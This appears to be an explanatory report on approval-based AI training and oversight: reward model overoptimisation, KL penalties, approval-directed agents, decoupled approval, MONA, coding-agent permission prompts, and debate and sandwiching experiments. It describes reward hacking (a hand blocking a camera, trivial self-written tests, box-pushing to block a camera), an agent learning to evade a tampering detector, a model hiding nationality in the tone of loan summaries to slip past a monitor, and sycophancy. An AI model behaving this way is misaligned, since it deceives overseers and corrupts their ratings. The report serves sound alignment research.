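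The gold-standard model in this study was itself trained on human ratings. The formulas therefore describe how far a reward model can depart from the ratings behind it, but they don't cover how ratings depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the robot hand as an example. If raters accept persuasive errors, as the readers and programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiments did, the gold score could keep rising while the answers get worse. The small reward models may also have shared some of the gold model's mistakes, which would make overoptimisation look milder than it would be with people.

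Stiennon and colleagues had already run a smaller test with human judges. They trained several summarisation models against an early version of their reward model, letting some move much further from the starting model than others. Raters compared the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences. So the reversal does occur with human judges, at least for a 2020 reward model on one task.

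Later work has found a similar pattern in other settings, though still mostly without human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers direct preference optimisation and similar methods, and measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, but a curve with the shape of the best-of-n formula fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than its exact form. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

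Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable result depends on the amount of data. Their theory treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, as in the worked example, and concludes that the possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developer allows. When K is small, the system hasn't moved far enough to use what the comparisons reveal. When K is large, the comparisons run out of information about which answers are better, and further movement risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

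A test of the part about data used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a formula in which the gain grows in proportion to M explained only 57%. Plain log M did almost as well as its square root, so the experiment shows strongly diminishing returns but can't always determine the exact curve. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

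If gains were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gains by only about 40%. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to solve the problem by collecting more of the same ratings. But the judge was again a model, and the researchers leave testing with human preferences to future work.

Anthropic's 2026 test of its preference model is more reassuring about a recent system. Picking the replies that the model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering replies. However, the test picked from at most 32 replies at a time, which gives a KL divergence of only about 2.5. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than that.

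### Penalties for moving too far

Liu and colleagues note that developers commonly limit overoptimisation by penalising a system for moving away from its starting model, as in InstructGPT's training. The penalty also holds back useful changes, since a system has to move away from that model to improve.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. For a given distance from the starting model, it raised the score from the small reward model but didn't measurably raise the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty is useful only to a developer who knows roughly where to stop. The reward keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so the developer can't use it to find that point and has to check some outputs another way, as Stiennon and colleagues did by asking raters to judge each model.

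In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL allowed before training stops should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies raising the limit by only a fixed amount.

The KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model gives a certain worthless output once in a million times, and the reward model scores it at 1,000. A new model that gives this output once in a hundred times and otherwise behaves as before gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL from the starting model is only about 0.08, compared with 3.6 for picking the best of 100 answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL and still be no more useful than the starting model.

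They also checked whether this was likely with two openly available reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 ordinary chatbot responses looked close to normally distributed, so extreme rewards didn't seem common enough for the trick to work. They then searched for text with an unusually high reward. If 1% of responses had been the best text they found, the average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

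This is encouraging for those two models, although light-tailed rewards don't guarantee light-tailed errors. The theory's reassuring result also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. For example, a reward model that overvalues length makes larger errors on longer answers. Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it wouldn't correct a bias towards length.

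### Several reward models, or new ratings

A developer can also train several reward models and average their scores, or use the lowest one. A poor output then scores well only if most or all of the models overrate it. In the worked example, averaging four models with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25, and the expected quality of the best of 100 outputs rises from 1.77 to 2.24. If half of each model's error variance is common to all four, quality rises only to 1.97, and adding more models could not raise it above 2.05.

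This limit matters in practice because reward models that learn from the same ratings are likely to share errors. Aouad and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which ensembles, or more cautious use of uncertain scores, reduced overoptimisation. In one of these studies, published in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

Fresh ratings address the problem more directly, because people judge the outputs the system now produces. The endless Pong rallies in Christiano and colleagues' experiments came from training without fresh ratings. InstructGPT's training used relatively few, since most of the comparisons were between outputs from models trained only by imitation.

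Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much fresh ratings might help. Suppose that a developer divides training into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh ratings before each one. If α and β stay the same in every stage and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term, multiplied by d, is the gain from the fresh ratings. Two stages add about 0.7βd to the gold score, and each further doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. Regressional Goodhart remains, because each new reward model still has random errors. The researchers didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the stages become very short.

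The calculation also treats every new label as correct. New ratings can show a developer that a system has found a fault in the reward model, but only if the raters notice the fault. Collecting thumbs-up ratings more often wouldn't have corrected the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because many users liked the flattering answers.

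## Rating an agent's actions instead of their outcomes

AI agents work in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages, so people can approve or reject their work at several points. Suppose Dana asks an agent to free up space on her team's shared drive. She could give the finished result a thumbs-up the next morning, when she sees that the drive has plenty of room. She could instead rate the agent's plan to delete a folder of old exports, based on the effects she expects. Or the agent could show her a deletion command and wait for her to click "Allow", which would give it permission to act.

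Dana's rating of the result can reflect events nobody foresaw, but by then the agent has had all night to affect what she sees, for example by moving files to a place she never checks. She rates the plan before the agent has done anything, so nothing it does later can raise that rating, but the rating's accuracy depends on how well she can predict the plan's results. She might click "Allow" only because she saw no reason to object, or without reading the command.

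Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The robot hand blocking the camera's view is an example. An agent that acts over many steps has more ways to do this, because an early step can change how a later one looks to the person rating it. Rating actions by their expected effects is one way to remove the benefit of changing how later steps look.

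### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly a person, called the overseer, would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent instead takes the action it expects to serve its goal best. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed agent plays the move the overseer would think best. The approval-directed agent's play is therefore limited by whichever is weaker at chess, the agent or the overseer, although the overseer may take days over a decision that the agent makes in seconds.

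Christiano accepted this limit because he thought approval was easier to specify than a goal and safer to get slightly wrong. Choosing a goal for a very powerful agent means deciding which distant futures are good, and an agent with the wrong goal might never correct it. The designers of an approval-directed agent have to decide much less in advance. When something unexpected happens, the agent does what the overseer would approve of in that situation, and it can change its own design if the overseer would rate the change highly. Mistakes should also do less damage. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent would perform poorly but probably wouldn't become hostile.

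In *Abstract approval-direction*, a 2015 follow-up, Christiano argued that an overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can rate the choice well without knowing where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to contain it given the agent's evidence. Christiano also thought approval-direction would make an agent easier to switch off. An agent with a goal may calculate that it can do more good by staying on, but an approval-directed agent shuts down if the overseer would rate shutting down highly.

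For this approach to work, the overseer's ratings have to reflect the stakes. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes that the overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking another route has 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives the other route 0.999 when the bridge is sound and 1 when it isn't, that route's expected rating rises to about 0.999, which is higher than the 0.99 for crossing, so the agent takes it.

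### Whether the danger returns inside the predictor

An approval-directed agent has to predict ratings well, and the reasoning behind a good prediction might itself be dangerous. In his original proposal, Christiano considered one version of this worry, in which the agent runs a calculation because the result will help it predict the overseer's rating, and so has a goal after all. He proposed applying approval at that level too, so that the agent runs the calculation because the overseer would rate running it highly. This can't go on forever, because predicting a rating means moving data around inside a computer, and the agent can't look up approval for every movement. Christiano pointed out that the same regress occurs in goal-directed programs, and that in both cases the lowest-level steps just follow the code.

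Christiano reported a more specific objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. A system that models people might learn a general rule, such as that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but get their idea of utility slightly wrong. It might then predict that its users would approve of an action that kills them.

Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction. Even the vaguest understanding of people includes knowing that they don't approve of being killed, so a predictor good enough to be useful should have learned it. In *Abstract approval-direction* he also argued that a mistake in the agent's internal reasoning is unlikely to cause harm by itself. The mistake would have to do irreversible damage while the agent was still choosing a single action, since the agent wouldn't take a bad action with a low predicted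 rating.

The reply is convincing for most actions an agent might consider, but less so for the one it selects. Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating also selects for errors in the prediction, just as choosing from 10,000 outputs exposed rare faults in a reward model. Even if the prediction is accurate, the action could still be harmful, because the overseer might approve it by mistake.

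Christiano acknowledged that training such an agent on people's actual ratings could teach it to propose actions whose descriptions distort the judgement of anyone who reads them. He noted that some researchers considered this a deal-breaker. The problem is at least narrower than it is for a goal-directed agent, which could affect its reward through anything it does in the world.

### Asking about a different action

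Approval of actions offers little protection if the agent can alter the ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. Training on the answers could teach the assistant to make the user easier to satisfy.

In their model, the overseer's true approval of action a in situation s is δ(s, a). Some actions lead to situations that add a bonus c to whatever rating the agent receives next. Ordinary training on approval rates the action that the agent has just taken, so it favours the action with the highest value of

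δ(s, a) + expected c

Suppose an assistant can either do its task, which the overseer rates 1, or press a hidden button, which the overseer rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. The assistant receives 1 for doing the task and a total of 10 for pressing the button, so training teaches it to press the button.

Decoupled approval, the solution that Uesato and colleagues propose, has the agent draw two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. Training then changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about. If the agent presses the button with probability p, the average ratings it receives are:

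| Action | Rated after the agent takes it | Rated when the agent asks about it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 1 + 10p |
| Press the button | 10 | 10p |

In the right-hand column, the button raises both ratings equally, because whether the agent has pressed it doesn't depend on which action it is asking about. Doing the task is still rated 1 higher for any p, so the agent gains nothing by pressing the button. Rating every proposal before the agent acts would give the same protection, but the agent would have to wait for each rating, whereas decoupled approval lets the overseer answer later.

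Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. An agent trained on true rewards that it could not alter supplied the approval ratings.

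| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, even without decoupling. The approval-trained agents learned from one action at a time, which gave them no incentive to seek out the blocks. They collected apples as intended until they came across a block, and then they threw it. Decoupling removed the incentive to do this and brought tampering down to 6%, the same rate as for the agent that gained nothing from it. Decoupling also helped with a different learning algorithm, though less completely, reducing tampering from 26% to 12%.

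The penalty's failure shows that an agent can learn to evade a monitor it is trained against. The researchers had trained a neural network to detect tampering, and it caught every case when they tested it on an agent it hadn't been trained on. But an agent trained against this detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The mathematical guarantee depends on the bonus being the same for every action the agent might ask about. Some actions raise approval specifically for themselves, as when an assistant sends its user a message arguing that such messages are helpful. Suppose the button added 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, and the agent pressed it with probability p. Asking about the button would then bring an average rating of 10p, while asking about the task would bring 1, so training would favour pressing the button once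 the agent already pressed it more than one time in ten. An agent that started out honest would be fairly safe, but one that already pressed the button often would learn to press it more.

Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer has to rate some actions that the agent never takes. This was easy for the simulated overseer in the game, which had learned from the true rewards, but a person would have to imagine what would have happened.

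### Taking away the reward for planning ahead

An agent can also earn undeserved approval without tampering with the rating, by using one step to prepare for another. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. This second kind can be much harder to detect, because each step may look harmless and the early steps can undermine the checks on later ones.

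MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with everything that follows from it, while MONA gives the agent no credit for later rewards:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of the action

The overseer rates each action by how useful they expect it to be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see why those actions would help.

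Farquhar and colleagues state the effect on incentives as a theorem about diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trained to maximise. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward, but under MONA they run only through the immediate situation and the current step's reward and approval. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the objective.

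The theorem therefore leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid multi-step hacks. The agent might carry out the first half of one because that half happens to look useful, or attempt one because of aims it picked up elsewhere in its training.

### Writing easy tests and blocking the camera

In one of the MONA experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's score depended mainly on the share of the tests it passed. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash and told it to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to make much difference.

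After about 500 training steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to make the second task easy. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program then returned the list unchanged. Because of a small penalty for long programs, this scored slightly higher than a correct answer. Calling the sorting function would have added eight characters and lowered the score by 0.016 points. Later in training, the model wrote programs that always returned a fixed value.

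The model trained with MONA earned less reward on its own tests but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. They repeated both kinds of training ten times. Both models received the same ratings, and neither was penalised for easy tests. Under MONA, the model gained nothing in the first step from making the second step easier. The method's most attractive feature is that it worked even though the overseer never noticed the problem.

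The camera experiment is a game on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that plays as intended earns a little under 1 point. An agent that first blocks the camera's view with a box can then push both boxes into the hole, which earns 1.5 points even if it takes all 50 moves.

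*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final results for neural-network agents from data that Google DeepMind released. After ordinary reinforcement learning, agents cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA cheated in none and played as intended in 99.9%. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated, and training it with MONA made it stop. This suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering how to cheat.

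The approval in this game was calculated from perfect play of the intended game, which no human overseer could match. Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval. The agents then needed to learn from rewards several moves ahead to play well, and up to a point they could do so without cheating. When they learned from rewards further ahead than that, they started to block the camera.

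### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent failures that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still look at the tests when it wrote its program and hard-code the expected answer to each one. MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy either, because a flattering reply earns approval immediately. Farquhar and colleagues recommend dividing tasks into steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. This is sensible for a long programming job, but a reply to a question about a personal conflict is already a small step, and people still rated flattering replies higher.

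The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's agent would be optimal if the approval reflected perfect play, and at least as good as a human expert if the approval accurately reflected how well the expert would do from each position. So the agent can surpass its overseer, but it will usually earn less reward than an agent trained the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' mistakes.

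The protection also disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. A third experiment, on loan applications, shows why. A language model summarised each application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while income and expenses matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model could score at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 without using nationality.

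Ordinary reinforcement learning took the model above 0.4 without triggering the monitor. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, and in this data the right decision for English applicants was to reject them. The model trained with MONA stayed at about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

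The researchers then changed the approval calculation by having a fixed model read each summary and make the decision, and they rated the summary by the result. The model in training soon learned to slip nationality into its summaries again, because this helped the fixed model choose correctly. Well-informed human forecasters could cause the same problem. If an overseer asked experts to predict how well each summary would work, the experts might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict success. The overseer would then reward the signal without knowing it was there.

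This result conflicts with the earlier suggestion that developers show raters a simulation of the consequences before asking for a rating. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hindsight ratings make multi-step reward hacking possible again, and that foresight combined with better detection of single-step failures would be safer for systems far more capable than people. The better approach seems to depend on what the system can influence. Hindsight exposes a shopping assistant's false claim that a vacuum cleaner has a filter, because the assistant can't change the product the buyer sees. But if an agent controls the evidence of its own success, it can make a failure look like a success even in hindsight.

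The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by agents, and attributes much of the problem to rewarding only the final state of a task. But there is still little evidence about how MONA works with a realistic overseer. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera game with classifiers trained on examples of play. The best agent never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time.

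This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The agent had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat. One of the classifiers had also learned to recognise cheating from labelled examples, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because it should work when the overseer can't recognise cheating.

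### What permission to act shows about coding agents

Coding agents write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask for permission before doing something risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, cites a 93% approval rate among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the study's own survey, 47.7% of respondents believed they read the requests carefully.

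Attentive and inattentive users can have the same high approval rate. If 7% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer would refuse exactly those and approve 93%. A user who refused 7% at random without reading any would also approve 93%, including about 93% of the bad ones. A better test is to have an agent overstep its instructions on purpose and count how often people stop it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses this design to compare approval of individual actions with automated review and with rules that users write in advance.

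Surveys suggest that even careful people approve many of an agent's actions without reviewing them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because an agent can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the finished program.

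The 61% may overstate the danger, since "at least one type" would include someone who approves harmless actions without checking them but checks everything else. The sample was also not representative. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, hasty and suspicious ones.

Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. A likely explanation is that heavy users of agents hear about more incidents and also tire of approval requests, though the survey can't confirm this. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records from Claude Code, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of these users may have been watching the work as a whole instead of checking each request, which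 could be a reasonable way to supervise an agent that makes hundreds of requests.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the request what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on what is in the file. At least six reports involved both. All 290 reports involve damage, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

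Premise 3 fails when requests are uninformative, because even an attentive person can't see what makes the action good or bad. An agent that listed the files a command would delete would give the user something to judge. Asking less often might also help, but someone still has to decide which actions need approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* summarises an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents. The analysis found that people often have to choose between approving requests repeatedly and relying on an automated reviewer whose reasons they can't see.

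For training, a click on "Allow" is a poor substitute for the considered rating in Christiano's proposal. It records that a person let the agent continue, perhaps after a second's thought, and it looks the same whether the action was excellent or barely acceptable. Refusals are probably more informative, since a person has to notice something before refusing, but they are rare.

Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more freedom, and more than half of the answers were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible. A mistaken approval matters less when the action can be reversed. If Dana's agent moved the old exports to a folder she could restore them from, she could approve the plan quickly and still correct her mistake when a colleague came looking for a file.

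## Judging systems more capable than their evaluators

Premise 6 holds only if approval still reflects what people want when a system knows more, or reasons better, than the people who rate it. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Julian Michael asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Dana would find out that the agent had wrongly deleted a folder when a colleague came looking for a file. But if she had asked it for a legal strategy against her employer, she might never learn that a better one existed.

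### The argument that approval must fail

The case against premise 6 is that raters can reward only the qualities they can assess, and they can assess less of what matters as systems take on harder work. If so, training will fail to improve the qualities that nobody can assess, or will weaken them in favour of ones that people can see, because it reinforces whatever earns approval.

A small model makes the argument more exact. Say that a system can attempt a task honestly and succeed with probability a, or take a shortcut that always produces polished but wrong work. The rater rejects wrong work with probability c and correct work with probability f. An honest attempt wins approval with probability a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − c), and the shortcut wins it with probability 1 − c. The honest attempt is therefore ahead by

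a × (c − f)

Training favours honest attempts over shortcuts as long as the rater rejects wrong work more often than correct work. Suppose honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, shortcuts always produce wrong work, and the rater rejects 70% of wrong work and 10% of correct work. Honest attempts then win approval 66% of the time and shortcuts 30%. On a harder task, the same rater might reject only 20% of wrong work, because the errors are subtle, and 30% of correct work, because it looks unfamiliar. If honest attempts still succeed 60% of the time, approval rises to 74% for them and 80% for shortcuts, so training favours shortcuts.

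Raters have already reached this point in at least one experiment. In Wen and colleagues' first reading setup, readers misjudged 59% of the model's answers after it was trained. About half of the answers were correct, so the readers must have rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Failure isn't inevitable in the model. A rater who misses most errors still pushes training in the right direction if they reject a larger share of errors than of correct work. But a capable system has many shortcuts, and training will tend to settle on the one that raters reject least, just as it finds the outputs that a reward model overrates. Raters can therefore catch a much smaller share of the errors that training selects than of errors in general.

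### Where the argument can break

Checking sometimes gets harder more slowly than the work does, although the second step assumes that they keep pace. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Checking isn't always easier, though. One failed test proves that a program is wrong, but ruling out every possible failure can be harder than writing the program. Dana could check that the cases in her legal strategy exist, but she would struggle to notice that it left out her best argument.

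Waiting for the outcome can also reveal qualities that nobody could assess in advance, which weakens the first step. Companies often run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page on real visitors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience running such tests predicted the results of 50 tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. A company that runs the test can learn which page works better even if nobody there could have predicted the result.

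Outcomes are less useful for judging a system when they arrive years later or can't be undone. Dana, for example, may get only one chance to sue her employer. An agent may also fake the evidence of a good outcome, which is why MONA relies on an overseer's foresight instead.

Raters' ability to assess AI systems may also grow as those systems become more capable, if raters can use other AI systems to check them. And the third step assumes that a system learns exactly what its raters reward, when it might instead learn the rule they were trying to apply. Whether either possibility rescues premise 6 is an empirical question, and researchers have tried to test both.

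### Sandwiching

Researchers can't score people's judgments of an AI system's work if nobody knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this, now called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that experts can judge, then ask non-experts to judge an AI system's work on it, with whatever help the researchers want to test. They treat the experts' verdicts as the correct answers. The method is called sandwiching because the system is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes it as the dominant way to measure progress on the problem.

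In Dana's case, employment lawyers would know which strategies were sound, and the experiment would measure how closely Dana, with help, could match their judgments. If the help worked, developers could cautiously try it on questions the lawyers couldn't answer.

The results translate directly into the model above. When half of the outputs are correct, a judge's accuracy is

1/2 + (c − f)/2

Evaluators who are 50% accurate approve honest work no more often than shortcuts, while those who are 75% accurate approve it 50 percentage points more often.

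One simple way to help evaluators is to give them critiques. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to point out bugs in code. People had inserted many of the bugs on purpose, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The model caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with the model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone. A critic that flagged everything would raise c and f together, so the incentive for honest work would be no stronger than before.

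### Debate between advisers

A rater who can't judge the work may be unable to judge a critique of it either. Debate addresses this by having two equally able AI systems argue for different answers and respond to each other's criticisms, after which a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that's true, a system trained to win debates should learn to make true claims, because its opponent would expose false ones.

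Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with people playing the advanced systems. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they hadn't read. In a debate, two people each argued for a different answer and could show the judge short quotations that the software confirmed as genuine. Other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers call this arrangement consultancy and describe it as a worst-case version of RLHF, since one adviser seeks the approval of a person who can't check the answer. Twelve of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The researchers also ran both arrangements with GPT-4 as the adviser.

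Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a similar task with a newer version of GPT-4. To make its arguments more persuasive, they had it write 16 versions of each and used a model to choose the most convincing. They also trained 30 human judges and kept the best 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

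| Advisers | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The 84% is fairly close to the best possible score, which Michael and colleagues put at about 92.5% because some questions were flawed or ambiguous. Their judges had seen only 3.5% of the story on average by the end of a debate, so they were relying on the arguments rather than just piecing the text together.

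Consultancy did better than might be expected for a worst case. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time, so c was 60%, and the overall accuracy of 74% implies that f was about 12%. If an assistant gave correct answers 90% of the time, instead of half the time as in the experiment, and the judges' error rates stayed the same, about 95% of the answers they accepted would be correct. Approval can therefore remain informative about a mostly honest system even when the rater knows less than the system does.

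The judges in consultancy did much worse at knowing when they were right. Michael and colleagues asked them for probabilities and scored each judge by

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped there would score −1. Judges who questioned human advisers picked the correct answer 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, because their confident mistakes outweighed what they gained by being right more often. The penalty for extra rounds lowered their average by less than 0.2 points, so they would have scored below −1 even without it. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

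### Whether help keeps up with ability

Premise 6 depends more on how judges' accuracy changes as the advisers improve than on any single accuracy figure. In Michael and colleagues' study, the human debaters argued and used evidence better than GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84%, but lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself.

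Khan and colleagues found the same pattern more clearly by using language models as judges, which let them test many advisers. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone consultants did. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more, probably because the text contained better evidence for that answer. This is good evidence that selecting for approval can strengthen or weaken the link between approval and truth, depending on whether someone with the same information can object.

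The judges' mistakes fit this account. In human consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser in 52% of the mistaken verdicts, and more skilful advisers would make this problem worse. In human debate, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence in 46% of the mistaken verdicts, which a more skilful debater would do less often.

However, both experiments relied on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. The advisers' only guaranteed advantage was that they had read the text. A system that reasons better than its judge might construct a long argument with a flaw that the judge can't understand even after the opponent explains it. The opponent might also know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the flaw.

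### Newer experiments with people as judges

Later results have been weaker where judges had less to rely on. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time after AI debates about disputed factual claims. Language models that imitated particular people were right up to 78.5% of the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters had no source text that participants couldn't see. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate, then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from a single adviser instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

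The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but the group started well below 50% accuracy. The percentages imply that it had about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80. With groups this small, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, or than the consultancy group's 48.8%. It is also far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. Their judges were trained and screened and could rely on verified quotations, while Carro and colleagues recruited ordinary participants online and limited each speech to 100 words.

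Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues took votes within groups and gave confident members more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting members discuss the debate before voting didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, so a developer could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for closer checking, though this would leave many questions unsettled.

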